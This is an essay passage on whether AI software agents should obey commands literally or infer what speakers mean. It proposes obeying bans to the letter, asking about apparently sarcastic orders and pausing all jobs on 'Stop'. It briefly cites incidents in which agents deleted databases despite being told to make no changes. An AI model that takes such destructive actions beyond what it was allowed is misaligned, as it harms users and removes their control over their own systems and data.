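The worst incidents are also better evidence for literal obedience than against it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, and at PocketOS nobody had asked for a deletion, so an agent that did only what its user said would have left both databases alone.

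An agent that guesses at moods can also fail by ignoring a sincere order. Suppose the manager is selling her computer, has copied her files and wants the disk wiped, but she is tired and sounds irritated. If the agent decides that she is only venting and does nothing, she may hand the buyer a disk full of client records. Speech models already tend to misclassify sincere but expressive speech as sarcastic, so the agent would ignore people who speak with feeling more often than it ignored others.

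A software agent can't rely on literal obedience alone. If it did, it would erase a manager's files when the manager was being sarcastic. And it can't even start on a command like "clean up old branches" without inferring which branches to clean up and how.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent use its guesses about what a speaker means only to become more careful. It should follow a ban to the letter, even if it thinks of a good reason to break it, and treat a permission as covering only what the words and situation clearly support. If it suspects that an order is sarcastic, it should ask rather than silently ignore it. If the manager answers "Yes, wipe the whole disk", the agent should do so, however cross she sounds, because the files are hers. For a live database that other people depend on, the agent may also need someone else's approval.

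The compromise takes some of the user's time, because the agent will sometimes ask about orders that she thought were clear. But it shouldn't ask before obeying "Stop!" A user who shouts "Stop everything!" may be exaggerating and want only one of several jobs halted. The agent should still normally pause them all first and then ask which to resume, since a needless pause usually wastes a few minutes and another deletion could do far more harm.
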